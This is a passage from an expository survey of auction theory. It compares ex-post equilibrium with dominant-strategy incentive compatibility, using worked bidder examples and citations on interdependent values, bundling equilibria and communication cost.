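Whether the two notions differ can depend on payments. Rubinstein and colleagues give an example in which one bidder, here called Ann, has one of two valuations, L or R. She announces L or R, and Bob then announces a or b. If her true valuation is L, her utilities without payments are as follows.

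| | Bob then announces a | Bob then announces b |
|---|---|---|
| Ann announces L | 10 | 7 |
| Ann announces R | 8 | 1 |

Suppose Ann's valuation is L. If Bob's announcement doesn't depend on hers, she does better by announcing L, whatever he announces. But if Bob announces b when she announces L and a when she announces R, honesty earns her 7 and lying earns her 8. Now suppose the auctioneer pays Ann 2 whenever she announces L and Bob announces b. Her utility of 7 becomes 9, so the worst she can get by being honest exceeds the best she can get by lying. The payment gives her no reason to lie if her valuation is R, because honesty then always earns her 10, while announcing L would earn her at most 2. Honesty is now dominant for her, although the messages and the outcomes they lead to are the same as before.

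Dobzinski and colleagues derive a general condition on prices in dominant-strategy mechanisms. Suppose that, given everything written so far and the others' messages in the current round, Ann could still win the bundle S whether she now writes x or y, and that each message is the honest one for some valuation she might have. Then S must cost her the same after either message. If it could cost 9 after x and 0 after y, the others could act as if they had valuations that lead to a price of 9 when she writes x, and different valuations that lead to a price of 0 when she writes y. If Ann's honest message were x and she would win S for 9, she would then gain by writing y instead. Ex-post compatibility requires only the taxation principle here, which demands equal prices only when the others' valuations stay the same.

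### Behaviour that fits no valuation in the class

When the valuation class is narrow, a bidder can behave in a way the ex-post guarantee doesn't cover, even without reacting to anyone. Dobzinski and colleagues consider auctions of identical units in which each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. With two bidders, the best division is where their values for an extra unit cross, and a binary search can find that point by comparing only a few of those values.

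With two units, the auctioneer might begin the search by comparing what a second unit would add for Ann with what a single unit is worth to Bob. If Ann's value is higher, she gets both units. Otherwise the auctioneer compares what a single unit is worth to Ann with what a second would add for Bob, and Ann gets one unit if her value is higher and none if it isn't. Bob gets the rest. Both then state any values the auctioneer still needs to calculate VCG prices, and pay those prices.

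Suppose one unit is worth 5 to Ann and a second adds 4, while Bob values two units at 12 and one alone at nothing. If both answer honestly, the auctioneer compares Ann's 4 with Bob's 0 and gives her both units. Her VCG price is Bob's loss of 12, so her utility is 9 − 12 = −3. If she had claimed that a second unit adds nothing, the search would have gone on to compare her 5 with Bob's 12. Bob would have won both units, and Ann would have paid nothing.

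Bob answered every question truthfully in this example, but the auction's designer assumed that no bidder had a valuation like his, so the ex-post guarantee for Ann doesn't cover this case. The same limit applies to individual rationality, the usual assurance that an honest bidder won't lose money. Qiu defines it only for cases in which everyone follows a prescribed strategy.

An auctioneer could notice that Bob's answers contradict the assumption about his valuation, but may have no way to detect a contingent strategy. If Ann bids 10 and Bob then bids 9, the record is the same as if Bob were honest and had a value of 9. Dobzinski and colleagues show that a designer can delete every message that no valuation would call for, without destroying dominance or adding communication. After this, honest bidders with some valuations could have produced any possible record. The auctioneer could see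 that Bob's plan fits no value only by knowing what he would have done after a different bid.

### Ex-post compatibility as a property of the rule

Once the designer has deleted such unused messages from a protocol, the mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible exactly when the auction rule it carries out is truthful. Suppose the others honestly follow the strategies for $v_{-i}$ and Ann sends whatever messages she likes. Play ends at a leaf that honest bidders with some valuations could reach, so there is a valuation $v_i'$ for which Ann's messages would have been honest. Her deviation therefore has the same effect as honestly playing the strategy for $v_i'$.

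Designers can therefore take any protocol that finds the allocation of a truthful rule, add separate protocols that calculate the payments, and obtain an ex-post mechanism, as Rubinstein and colleagues explain. This method does not generally produce dominant strategies, because Bob could watch how Ann behaves while the bidders are working out the allocation and then change his answers when the bidders work out her price.

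However, the payments have to be part of the protocol. Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, consider two bidders for one item. Suppose Ann states her value and Bob says only whether his is higher. With whole-number values from 0 to 15, this finds the right winner with 5 bits instead of the 8 needed for two full bids. But if Ann wins, her price should be roughly Bob's value, which he hasn't revealed. Fadel and Segal show that no choice of payments makes this protocol ex-post incentive compatible.

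### Reporting everything at once

Ex-post and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility are equivalent when each bidder sends a single message, a valuation from the class, without first seeing the others' messages. Rubinstein and colleagues explain that this is because every available strategy is then the honest strategy for some valuation.

To prove this, take an ex-post mechanism of this kind and any strategies $t_{-i}$ that the others might play. There is no earlier message to react to, so each of these strategies amounts to sending a fixed valuation $w_j$ from the class. A bidder whose true valuation was $w_j$ would honestly send the same message, so $t_{-i} = s_{-i}(w_{-i})$. The ex-post inequality holds for all valuations of the others, including $w_{-i}$, so

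$$u_i(v_i;\, s_i(v_i),\, t_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(v_i;\, t_i,\, t_{-i})$$

for every strategy $t_i$. Since $t_{-i}$ was arbitrary, honesty is dominant. The proof relies on bidder i's utility depending on the others only through their messages, so it would not work if the value of the items to i depended on what the others knew.

The restriction to valuations from the class also matters. Suppose a sealed second-price auction also gave Bob a button that fines Ann 5 if her bid is an even number. If Bob plays honestly, he never presses it, whatever his value, so honesty remains an ex-post equilibrium. But if Ann values the item at 10 and Bob presses the button, she would do better to bid 11.

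Nisan proves more generally that an ex-post equilibrium becomes a dominant-strategy equilibrium once the designer removes every strategy that a player would not use in equilibrium at any valuation. In the sealed auction, the designer only has to remove the button. When bids come in turn, removing messages isn't enough. Bob's true value might be 9 or 0, so he must be able to bid either after any bid of Ann's, and he can then choose between them based on her bid. To prevent that, the auctioneer would have to make him choose his bid before he sees hers, which turns the auction into a sealed one.

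### The revelation principle

By a form of the revelation principle, any rule that a protocol implements in ex-post equilibrium can also be implemented in dominant strategies. In the new protocol, all bidders report their whole valuations at once. The auctioneer works out what the prescribed strategies for those valuations would have done in the original protocol and imposes the resulting allocation and payments. A bidder who falsely reports $v_i'$ gets what the strategy $s_i(v_i')$ would have earned in the original protocol. The original ex-post guarantee rules out any gain from this when the others report valuations in the class, and the new protocol allows only such reports. For the auction with bids in turn, the construction gives the ordinary sealed second-price auction.

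So every truthful rule has a dominant-strategy protocol, but the principle doesn't guarantee a short one, because bidders have to send their whole valuations. Dobzinski and colleagues credit Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with observing that the conversion can lengthen communication exponentially.

Fadel and Segal bound the communication needed for a dominant-strategy guarantee by having bidders send complete plans of action instead of valuations. Suppose the original protocol takes b bits, sent one at a time. Its tree has at most $2^b - 1$ nodes at which a bidder sends a bit. If every bidder says in advance what they would send at each of their nodes, the auctioneer can play out the whole protocol without further messages. To rule out contingent strategies, the auctioneer accepts only plans that the protocol prescribes for some valuation. A 10-bit protocol therefore becomes a one-shot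 protocol of at most 1,023 bits.

The limit can be far higher than necessary. For the 45-bit rising-price auction, it is about 35 trillion bits, but sealed bids carry out the same rule with 12 bits. For some other rules, however, Rubinstein and colleagues proved that an exponential increase is unavoidable.

### The Bayesian notion

Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker than ex-post compatibility, and obvious strategy-proofness is stricter than dominance. The Bayesian condition requires only that the prescribed strategy be best on average when the others follow theirs and their valuations come from a known probability distribution. Every ex-post mechanism meets this condition for every distribution, because a strategy that is best against each combination of valuations is also best on average. But a strategy that is best on average may not be best against each combination. For example,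 Nisan shows that in a first-price auction between two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, it is a Bayesian equilibrium for each to bid half their value. If Ann's value is 0.8 and Bob bids half of his, a bid of x wins with probability 2x (for x up to 0.5), so her expected utility is 2x(0.8 − x), which is highest at x = 0.4. If she learned that Bob's value was 0.2, she would regret that bid, because any bid just above 0.1 would have won.

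Because a Bayesian bidder might act differently after learning such things, Fadel and Segal note that the designer may have to hide some messages. Ex-post mechanisms don't require this. Under either of the stronger notions, bidders can also ignore their beliefs about how the others' valuations are distributed, as Feng and Liu (2026) observe in *Stable Mechanisms*. In some settings, this extra robustness doesn't reduce expected surplus or any participant's expected utility. In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues consider settings where each participant's private information is a single number, independent of the others', and utility is linear in that number. They prove that every Bayesian mechanism then has a dominant-strategy counterpart with the same total expected surplus and the same expected utility for each participant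 at every value they might have. The counterpart may choose different outcomes in individual cases. The equivalence can fail when private information consists of several numbers, as it does for most valuations in a combinatorial auction. A Bayesian mechanism can then raise more revenue than any dominant-strategy one.

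## The case for ex-post equilibrium as the standard

An auctioneer who has found a truthful rule still has to choose a protocol for it. Under the ex-post standard, this choice doesn't affect incentives, so the auctioneer can look for a short or convenient protocol without the new proof that the dominant-strategy standard would require for each one. Much of the case for ex-post equilibrium rests on this difference. The rest concerns what bidders have to know, and settings where useful auctions rarely have dominant strategies.

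### Any protocol for a truthful rule

A second-price auction can be run in two steps. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a whole-number value from 0 to 15 for one item. Each first says whether their value is at least 8. If only one says yes, that bidder wins and pays whatever value the other then states. If both give the same answer, both state their values, and the higher bidder wins and pays the lower value.

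An honest bidder who has said yes would never state a value of 3, so the designer should prune that answer and then accept only numbers from 8 to 15. Every lie is then the same as acting like an honest bidder with a different value. If Ann's value is 10 but she says no and later states 5, she gets what an honest bidder with a value of 5 would get, and the second-price rule ensures that she can't gain from this while Bob is honest. Gao and Tang (2026) prove in *Private From Whom?* that the same holds for every pruned protocol that carries out a truthful rule, whatever its questions and their order.

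A designer may want to change protocols for reasons other than incentives, such as privacy, which is Gao and Tang's subject. In a sealed second-price auction, the auctioneer learns every bidder's value. In a rising-price auction, the auctioneer never learns the winner's value, and the bidders learn no more than they would from sealed bids. This can matter to a government. After a spectrum auction in New Zealand revealed a large gap between what the winner was willing to pay and what it actually paid, the public criticized the government. Since both protocols carry out the same truthful rule, a seller can switch from one to the other without checking the ex-post guarantee again. Gao and Tang point out that a Bayesian guarantee might not hold after such a switch, because bidders may learn more before they act under the new protocol.

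The protocol also has to work out the payments, which can be much harder than finding the allocation. Rubinstein and colleagues construct a case with n + 1 possible outcomes, in which Bob privately knows a string of n bits. Ann's type specifies a position i in the string, and the outcome is either i or i + 1, depending on her type and Bob's bit at that position. She can send her type in about log n bits, and Bob can then announce the outcome. But a truthful rule must make Ann's payments for outcomes i and i + 1 differ by almost exactly $2^i$ if the bit is 1, and by almost nothing if it is 0. The difference between her payments for the first and last outcomes therefore encodes Bob's whole string, so every ex-post protocol needs on the order of n bits. Although the ex-post standard lets the designer choose any protocol, a short one may not exist.

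### Bidders who know nothing about their rivals

Dobzinski uses the ex-post standard in his work on menus partly because he considers it more appropriate for mechanisms that run in rounds. A second-price auction in which bidders bid in turn meets this standard, although truthful bidding isn't a dominant strategy there. The short protocols that implement VCG for gross substitutes bidders also meet it.

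In an ex-post equilibrium, as with dominance, bidders don't have to guess each other's valuations. Rozen and Smorodinsky (2018) add in *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* that, in the VCG equilibria they study, the prescribed strategy also stays optimal if the number of bidders changes.

The idea is older than its present name. Crémer and McLean's 1985 paper is about a monopolist whose customers have interdependent demands, so one customer's information affects what the good is worth to another. Bikhchandani (2006) notes in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet called the same condition "uniform equilibrium" in 1979, and that Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson called it "uniform incentive compatibility" in 1983.

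### When values depend on what others know

So far every bidder has known what each bundle is worth to them. An oil company bidding for a drilling site is in a different position. It has its own survey, but a rival's survey would also change its estimate of how much oil there is. In such a setting each bidder i has a private signal $s_i$, and the item is worth $V_i(s_i, s_j)$ to i when the other bidder's signal is $s_j$. Bidders report signals instead of valuations. Write $x_i$ for 1 if i wins and 0 if not, and $t_i$ for i's payment, both of which depend on the reports. Ex-post incentive compatibility then requires

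$$V_i(s_i,s_j)\,x_i(s_i,s_j)-t_i(s_i,s_j)\;\ge\;V_i(s_i,s_j)\,x_i(s_i',s_j)-t_i(s_i',s_j)$$

for all true signals $s_i$ and $s_j$ and every false report $s_i'$. For dominance, the inequality must also hold when j reports some other signal $r_j$. The allocation and the payments then depend on $r_j$, while the item's worth to i still depends on the true $s_j$.

Suppose Ann and Bob are bidding for an item, and each bidder's value is their own signal plus half the other's. The bidder with the higher signal also has the higher value, so an efficient auction gives that bidder the item. The winner pays what their value would be at the lowest signal with which they would have won, as in the second-price auction. If Bob reports r, Ann wins with any signal above r, so her price is r + r/2 = 1.5r. If Ann's signal is 10 and Bob's is 6, and both report honestly, the item is worth 13 to Ann and she pays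 9. If Bob's signal were 12, the item would be worth 16 to her, but winning it would cost 18, so she is better off losing. As long as Bob is honest, Ann can't gain by misreporting.

Now let Ann's signal be 10 and Bob's 0. If both are honest, Ann wins and pays nothing for an item worth 10 to her. If Bob reports 9.9 instead, she still wins, but she pays 1.5 × 9.9 = 14.85 for an item still worth 10. She would have done better to report a signal below 9.9 and lose. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy, even though both bidders report once and at the same time. The problem arises because the item's worth to Ann depends on Bob's true signal, while her price depends on the signal he reports. With private values, his report could still change her price, but the item's worth to her wouldn't depend on his signal.

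Changing the prices doesn't help. Suppose signals can be anything from 0 to 20. Fix Bob's report, and let p be what Ann pays if she wins minus what she pays if she loses. Whatever Bob reports, his true signal could add anywhere from 0 to 10 to Ann's value. If Ann wins with signal s, dominance requires s to be at least p, in case Bob's signal is 0. If she loses with signal s, it requires s + 10 to be at most p, in case his signal is 20. No p can meet the first requirement just above the signal at which she starts to win and the second just below it. So in a deterministic auction with dominant strategies, Ann's report can't affect whether she wins.

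The ex-post standard allows many more auction rules. Goyal and Narayanan (2021), in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, find the exact condition for ex-post incentive compatibility with a single item when each bidder's value is a convex, non-decreasing function of their own signal. Ann's value may be the same across a range of low signals. For example, if the item is worth the highest of all the signals to everyone, and Bob's signal is 6, then it is worth 6 to Ann whether her own signal is 0 or 5. Within this range, her chance of winning may vary in any way. Above it, her chance must never fall as her signal rises, and must be at least as high as anywhere in the range. They call this condition eventual monotonicity. With private values, it reduces to the familiar requirement that raising a bid never turns a winner into a loser.

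Efficient allocation can violate this condition. Suppose Ann's value is her signal plus 5 and Bob's is twice her signal. Efficiency requires Ann to win when her signal is below 5 and lose when it is above 5. With a signal of 4, the item is worth 9 to her, so the price can be at most 9. With a signal of 6, it is worth 11, so the price must be at least 11 to keep her from claiming a lower signal, and no single price meets both limits. Eric Maskin showed in 1992 that the efficient rule may not be ex-post implementable without a condition called single crossing, which rules out cases like this one. In its usual form, single crossing requires a bidder's signal to affect their own value at least as much as anyone else's.

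### Information with several parts

A bidder may know several separate things, such as how much oil a site holds and how cheaply their own company could extract it. Rivals care about the first but not the second. Philippe Jehiel, Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn, Benny Moldovanu and William Zame proved in 2006 that when values are interdependent and signals have more than one dimension, the only deterministic rules that are ex-post incentive compatible are, generically, those that ignore the reports.

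Bikhchandani shows that this impossibility doesn't extend to ordinary auctions. Jehiel and his co-authors assume that for any two outcomes, at least two participants care which one occurs. This is false in an auction where bidders care only about what they get themselves. For example, Ann is the only bidder who cares whether she gets an item or the seller keeps it.

For such auctions, Bikhchandani constructs ex-post mechanisms that do respond to the reports. Suppose Ann knows a common part c and a private part d, each between 0 and 20, and the item is worth c + d to her. It is worth 6 + c/2 to Bob, where the 6 comes from his own information. If c = 0 and d = 11, the item is worth 11 to Ann and 6 to Bob, so she should win. If c = 11 and d = 0, it is still worth 11 to Ann but 11.5 to Bob, so he should win. No ex-post auction can separate these cases, because Ann's price depends only on Bob's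 report. She would claim the item in both cases at any price below 11 and refuse it in both at any price above 11.

Bikhchandani's solution is to set the price high enough that Ann never wins when Bob values the item more. If her value is x, Bob's is at most 6 + x/2, which happens when all of x is common. Bob's value can exceed hers only if x is below 12, so Ann wins only if her value is above 12, and she then pays 12. Ann's report sets Bob's price in the same way. When the item is worth 11 to Ann and 6 to Bob, neither bidder's value reaches their price, so the auctioneer keeps the item. The construction assumes that values are continuous and never fall as signals rise, and that each bidder's signal affects their own value at least as much as the other's. It extends to several items when bidders' preferences are subadditive. Whenever the item is sold, it goes to the bidder who values it most,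 but it can go unsold when the two highest values are close.

### Robustness as a reason for the standard

Economists responded to Robert Wilson's call for a theory with fewer common-knowledge assumptions by moving to stronger equilibrium notions. But a designer who doesn't trust assumptions about bidders' beliefs might be expected to ask bidders for those beliefs and use the answers. In *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Chung and Ely (2004) ask why a seller who wants revenue would choose a simple dominant-strategy mechanism over a more complicated one that also uses beliefs.

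Suppose a seller has one item and knows how likely each combination of private valuations is, perhaps from past auctions, but doesn't know what the bidders believe about one another. A dominant-strategy auction earns the same expected revenue whatever the bidders believe, while revenue from other mechanisms can vary with those beliefs. Dominant-strategy auctions have a maxmin foundation if no other mechanism guarantees more expected revenue across all possible beliefs. They have the stronger Bayesian foundation if there is a single assumption about bidders' beliefs under which no other mechanism earns more.

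Chung and Ely's example has two bidders, here called Ann and Bob. Ann values the item at 4 or 9, and Bob values it at 5 or 11.

| | Ann's value is 4 | Ann's value is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's value is 11 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Bob's value is 5 | 3/10 | 3/10 |

The best dominant-strategy auction offers the item to Bob for 11 and, if he declines, to Ann for 9. It earns 7.1 on average. Suppose Ann thinks Bob's value is 11 with probability 2/5 when her own value is 4. The seller knows the true probability is 1/2 and could try to profit from the difference with a side bet. Ann would receive 1 if Bob's value turns out to be 5 and pay 1.20 if it turns out to be 11. She expects to gain 0.12 and the seller expects to gain 0.10. But if Ann's value is 9, she correctly puts the probability at 1/4, and the bet is worth 0.45 to her, so she would claim a value of 4 to get it. Counting both cases, the seller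 loses 0.12 on average from the bet alone. Chung and Ely prove that if Bob's beliefs follow the same pattern, no mechanism of any kind earns more than 7.1.

The general theorem needs a regularity condition on the distribution of valuations. A bidder's virtual valuation is their value minus an allowance for the surplus that selling to them at that value would leave to bidders with higher values. Regularity requires that if a bidder's virtual valuation is at least as high as a rival's, it would be strictly higher than the rival's at any higher value the bidder might have. The same must hold with zero in place of the rival's virtual valuation. Two more familiar conditions together guarantee regularity, a strong form of positive correlation between values and a hazard rate that rises with the value. Without regularity, the Bayesian foundation can fail. Chung and Ely give a distribution for which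 no belief about the bidders' beliefs would make a dominant-strategy auction optimal.

These bidders have private values and report only once, so ex-post and dominant-strategy compatibility coincide. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer truthful rules to Bayesian ones, but not to prefer either of the two stronger notions over the other. Yamashita and Zhu (2018), in *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, study interdependent values, where only the ex-post notion is of much use. They find that the foundations still hold, again under regularity, if the interdependence is only cardinal, meaning that others' information can change how much each type of a bidder would pay but not which type would pay more. For example, this condition holds when each of two bidders has a value equal to their own signal plus half the other's.

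The foundations generally fail when the interdependence is ordinal, meaning that others' information can change the order of the types. In one of Yamashita and Zhu's examples, the seller has a copy of the good for each bidder. Ann's type is X or Y, and Bob's information is low or high.

| Ann's type | Worth if Bob's information is low | Worth if it is high |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 |

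Under the assumed probabilities, the best ex-post mechanism charges Ann 1 if Bob reports "low", so that both types buy, and 2 if he reports "high", so that only type Y buys. Type X therefore keeps a surplus of 1 in the low case. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the seller can charge her about 1.29 for the good in the low case and about 0.29 in the high case, when she doesn't get the good. She still expects to gain about 0.21. Claiming to be type Y would gain her 1 in the low case and lose her 1 in the high case, for an expected gain of zero, so she has no reason to lie. The seller earns about 0.29 more from her in either case. By asking her for her beliefs and adjusting the two charges to her answer, the seller earns more whatever she believes, as long as she thinks both cases are possible.

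Yamashita and Zhu prove that, for bidders who rule nothing out, ex-post mechanisms have a foundation if and only if there is no ordinal interdependence. The result assumes regularity, that each bidder has a type that always values the good most, and that the others' types vary enough to separate any two of a bidder's types by what they receive. The same equivalence holds for all beliefs if the seller can set each bidder's quantity separately and the best ex-post mechanism sells a different positive quantity to every type. Ordinal interdependence is typical when private information has several parts, so the foundations are weakest in that case, which is also where ex-post auctions are hard to design.

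Tilman Börgers objected in 2013 that the seller may have a better choice even where the foundations hold. He constructed a mechanism that lacks the ex-post property but never earns less than the best dominant-strategy mechanism, whatever the bidders believe, and earns more for some beliefs. All these results concern revenue. An earlier theorem by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is more relevant to a designer who wants a particular allocation for each combination of types, as a welfare maximizer usually does. According to Yamashita and Zhu's summary of the theorem, any such goal that is achievable whatever the agents believe about one another must satisfy ex-post incentive compatibility.

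### What the field means by "truthful"

Researchers disagree about which notion is usual. Dobzinski wrote that work in algorithmic mechanism design usually defines truthful mechanisms by dominant strategies, and he presented his own use of ex-post equilibrium as a departure. Ron and colleagues (2024) call a mechanism truthful whenever its underlying rule is truthful. They say that most of the same literature does this too and describe the ex-post notion as "standard", though neither they nor Dobzinski counted how often each definition is used.

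Some of the disagreement is probably about wording. The two notions coincide when bidders report their whole valuations at once, so an author who writes "dominant strategies" about such an auction may mean only that the rule is truthful. Gao and Tang, for instance, call a rule dominant-strategy incentive compatible when it satisfies the inequality that Ron and colleagues call truthfulness, and then prove that the rule's pruned protocols are ex-post incentive compatible. A theorem about "truthful mechanisms" with several rounds is ambiguous unless the paper specifies which notion applies.

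### Relying on the others to conform

Dobzinski roughly describes ex-post equilibrium as making honesty a dominant strategy as long as the other players avoid "crazy" strategies. A defender can call this assumption mild because the prescribed strategies are best replies to one another, so each bidder only has to expect the others to act in their own interests.

But departing from the prescribed strategy may not hurt a bidder. When Bob had a signal of 0 and reported 9.9, he lost the auction and paid nothing, as he would have if he had been honest. The lie would have hurt him only if Ann's signal had been lower. If it had been 8, for example, he would have won and paid 12 for an item worth 4 to him. Self-interest deters Bob from lying only if he thinks such a case is likely enough, so Ann's confidence that he will be honest depends on his beliefs about her. A bidder who sees the other's bid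 first may be able to lie without this risk.

### Other equilibria of the VCG auction

An auction can also have more than one ex-post equilibrium. Honest reporting is dominant in the VCG auction, but Tennenholtz's *Ex-Post Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions* describes another ex-post equilibrium, in which every bidder reports their true value for the full set of items and 0 for everything else. If Bob does this, giving Ann even one item reduces his reported value to 0, so she would pay the same price for any bundle. The full set is worth the most to her, so she can do no better than bid her true value for it.

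In the earlier example, Ann valued a at 6, b at 5 and the pair at 8, while Bob valued them at 5, 1 and 6. If both bid only on the pair, Ann gets both items for 6, and welfare is 8 instead of 10. Her utility is 2, compared with 4 when both report all their values. But she can't do better by changing only her own bids, because winning just a or just b would also cost her 6.

Ron Holzman, Noa Kfir-Dahav, Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz found a family of these "bundling equilibria" in 2004. The bidders agree on a collection of bundles, report their true values for those, and ignore the rest. The collection must include the empty bundle, the union of any two of its non-overlapping bundles, and the items left when any one of its bundles is removed from the full set. Holzman and Monderer then proved that with at least three bidders, VCG has no other ex-post equilibria.

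Welfare can be much lower in these equilibria. Rozen and Smorodinsky consider N bidders and N items, where each bidder wants a different item and values any bundle containing it at 1, except the full set, which they value at slightly more. If everyone bids honestly, each bidder gets their item and welfare is N. If everyone bids only on the full set, one bidder gets everything and welfare is barely above 1. They prove that welfare never falls by more than a factor of N, as long as bidders report their true values for the full set and for any other bundles they bid on.

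Extra equilibria arise because everyone knows in advance that each bidder's favorite outcome is winning everything. Rozen and Smorodinsky show that if participants may assign any value to any outcome, essentially the only ex-post equilibrium that survives changes in who takes part is for each participant to report their true values, possibly with the same constant added to all of them.

Tennenholtz argues that bidders may well choose a bundling equilibrium, because the dominant strategy can require an impossibly long report while a bid on the full set is a single number. The approximation ratio of an ex-post mechanism is therefore guaranteed in only one equilibrium, and bidders may play another. A dominant strategy doesn't prevent this, since the bundling equilibria belong to the same sealed auction in which honesty is dominant. Dominance does ensure that a bidder who can send the full report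 never regrets it, whichever equilibrium the others play. For a class that includes single-minded valuations, the ex-post guarantee also covers bids on the full set, because an honest bidder who wanted all the items or nothing would bid that way.

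## The case for requiring dominant strategies

An ex-post guarantee ensures that honest bidding is best only if every rival bids as some honest bidder would. Rivals may fail to do so because they misread the rules, use faulty bidding software or have valuations that the designer left out of the class. A dominant strategy remains best whether the others act, as Qiu puts it, rationally, adversarially or nonsensically.

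### Threats

A rival may also react to other bidders' messages on purpose. Suppose a seller runs a separate second-price auction for each of two items, a and b. Ann values each item at 10, Bob values each at 8, and both value the pair at the sum of its items. Ann bids on both items first, and Bob sees her bids before he makes his. If both bid truthfully, Ann wins both items, pays 8 for each and earns 4, while Bob earns nothing.

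Bob could instead tell Ann in advance how he will respond to her bids.

| Ann's bids for a and b | Bob's response | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 9 and 9 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 and 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Ann now gains by pretending that b is worth nothing to her, and welfare falls from 20 to 18. Bob has no reason to break his promise in either case. After the first pair of bids, he could win an item only by paying 10 for it. After the second, he gets b for nothing and would still have to pay 10 for a. The auction is nevertheless ex-post incentive compatible, because an honest Bob would make the same bids whatever Ann did.

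If the auctioneer collects all the bids at once, the threat stops working. Bob has to choose one pair of bids, and whichever pair he chooses, Ann does best by bidding 10 for each item. If he bids 0 for a and 8 for b, for example, she earns 12 by bidding honestly.

Bob can still hurt Ann when honest bidding is a dominant strategy. By bidding 9 for each item in the sealed auctions, he lowers her utility from 4 to 2, though she couldn't have done better by lying. Dominance can also protect her from losing money. If she has a strategy that never loses money, such as bidding 0 for everything, her dominant strategy can't lose money either, since it does at least as well whatever the others do. The ex-post guarantee doesn't provide this protection. In the earlier auction of two identical units, Ann lost 3 by answering honestly because Bob had a valuation the designer hadn't expected.

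Dominant strategies also help designers. Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, notes that they are considered straightforward to follow and make a mechanism's results easier to predict.

### Designs with dominant strategies

When all bidders report their valuations at the same time under a truthful rule, honesty is a dominant strategy, but this approach is practical only when the reports are short.

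For richer classes, a maximal-in-range rule can shorten the reports. If the auctioneer divides 20 items into four fixed blocks of five and never splits a block, each bidder reports 15 values, one for each non-empty combination of blocks, instead of 1,048,575 values for all the bundles. The auctioneer then allocates the blocks to maximize total reported value and charges VCG payments. Because all the reports arrive at once, honesty is a dominant strategy. Dobzinski and colleagues observe that almost all known deterministic truthful mechanisms for combinatorial auctions are maximal-in-range, and that in each of them the bidders start by reporting their values for every bundle they could win.

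The limited set of allocations doesn't guarantee dominant strategies by itself. Selling all the items as one lot is also a maximal-in-range rule, but the first bidder has no dominant strategy if bidders bid for the lot in turn.

Posted prices work for a different reason. The seller fixes the prices before a buyer arrives, and the buyer's choice settles both what they get and what they pay. Earlier buyers may have taken some of the items, but they acted before seeing this buyer's choice. Later buyers can see it but can no longer change what this buyer gets or pays.

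In an ascending auction for one fixed bundle, as in one for a single item, rivals can't reward a bidder for leaving early, even though there are many rounds. They can if the seller holds one ascending auction for item a and then another for item b. Bob could plan to let Ann have b for nothing if she gives up a at once, and to outbid her on both items otherwise.

### The extended parallel second-price auction

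*Mechanism Design for Perturbation Stable Combinatorial Auctions* (Fikioris and Fotakis, 2020) presents the extended parallel second-price auction described earlier. Bidders compete for the right to buy each item, then choose which rights to use. Suppose Ann and Bob have the following values.

| | a alone | b alone | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ann and Bob both bid their values for the single items. Ann wins the right to buy item a at Bob's bid of 1, and Bob wins the right to buy item b at Ann's bid of 1. Each buys the item and earns 1. Welfare is 4, the highest possible.

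If Ann bids less than 1 for a, she loses an item she could have bought at a profit. If she bids 3 for b, she wins the right to buy it for 2, but she won't use it because b is never worth more than 1 to her. In general, a bidder who underbids can only lose useful rights, and any extra rights won by overbidding are of no use to a subadditive bidder. Bob can't react to Ann's purchases, because her prices are final before either of them buys anything.

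Letting bidders choose what to buy in the second step is essential. Suppose Bob bids 1 for a and 0.5 for b. If Ann bids honestly, she wins the right to buy both items, buys only a, and earns 1. In a plain parallel auction, bidders must buy everything they win, so she would pay 1.5 for both items and earn 0.5. She would do better there by bidding 0 for b.

Fikioris and Fotakis prove that the plain auction is still ex-post incentive compatible for submodular bidders whose valuations are "2-stable", meaning that the best allocation stays uniquely best even if any one bidder's value for any single item doubles. The values in the table meet this condition. If Bob's bids of 1 and 0.5 were his true values, the condition would fail, because doubling Ann's value for b would make it better to give her both items. So even though everyone bids only once, the ex-post guarantee no longer covers Ann if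 Bob submits those bids. The condition applies to the combination of valuations, so it can fail even when each bidder's report would meet it alongside different reports from the others.

### Why these mechanisms are nearly one-shot

These designs all limit how much rivals' later messages can affect a bidder who has already made a choice. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that dominant-strategy mechanisms for general valuations must do this in a way they call semi-simultaneous.

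Consider the first point at which Ann's message depends on her valuation, with the others' messages in that round held fixed. A bundle is decisive at a price p if Ann now has a strategy that wins her the bundle, or a larger one containing it, for at most p, whatever the others do. In a semi-simultaneous mechanism, at most one message postpones the decision. After any other message, every bundle Ann might end up with is decisive at the lowest price at which any of her messages could have led to it.

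In an ascending auction, "in" is the special message, and "out" settles that Ann gets nothing and pays nothing. Dobzinski and colleagues also describe an auction that begins by offering a bidder item *a* for 1. Accepting settles the bidder's outcome. A bidder who declines will later see prices for bundles without *a*, which depend on what the other bidders say, and can still buy *a* for 1.

To see why there can't be two special messages, suppose that Ann can write x or y. If she writes x, she can buy only a, and Bob's later messages determine whether it costs 3 or 5. If she writes y, the same is true of b. Ann values either item, or both together, at 4. If she writes x, Bob may set the price of a at 5 when he would have set the price of b at 3. If she writes y, he may do the reverse. Neither message is always best, so she has no dominant strategy. When the class contains all monotone valuations,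 the designer has to allow, for any two bundles, for a bidder who wants either one in this way.

Multiple rounds can still save communication. In another example from Dobzinski and colleagues, Ann can win items only from one half of the set, and Bob only from the other. Both have additive valuations. Each first reports their value for one particular item they can't win, which determines a pair of items for the other bidder. Each then receives the item they prefer from their pair, say at no charge. Because they send the first messages simultaneously, neither can choose the other's pair in response to the message they receive. The auction takes on the order of log m bits, while any one-round version needs on the order of m log m.

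### Would rivals use contingent strategies?

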